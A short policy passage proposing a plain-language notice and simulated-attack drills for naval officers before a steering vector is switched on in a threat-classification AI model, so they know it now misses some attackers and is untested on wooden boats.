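The memorandum orders a training curriculum on the use, capabilities and limitations of AI. General training of this kind would help officers understand why a model can change, but it would not tell them that theirs changed on Tuesday. Before the vector is switched on, every officer who will stand watch should receive a short notice such as this:

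- The model will label fewer small boats hostile.
- It may miss some attackers that it used to catch.
- Nobody has tested it on wooden boats, so classify those by hand.
- Check every unlabelled boat at least once every three minutes.
- The screen marks each assessment made with the vector on.
- If the model seems wrong, withhold its labels and report the contact.

The notice leaves out the layer and the vector's length because officers cannot act on them. It describes the new errors as well as the improvement, because officers told only that the model now raises fewer false alarms could trust it more just when it has begun to miss attackers. The navy should then run each watch through simulated attacks that the original model catches and the steered one misses. Officers who still wait for a "hostile" label in those drills are not ready to use the vector at sea.
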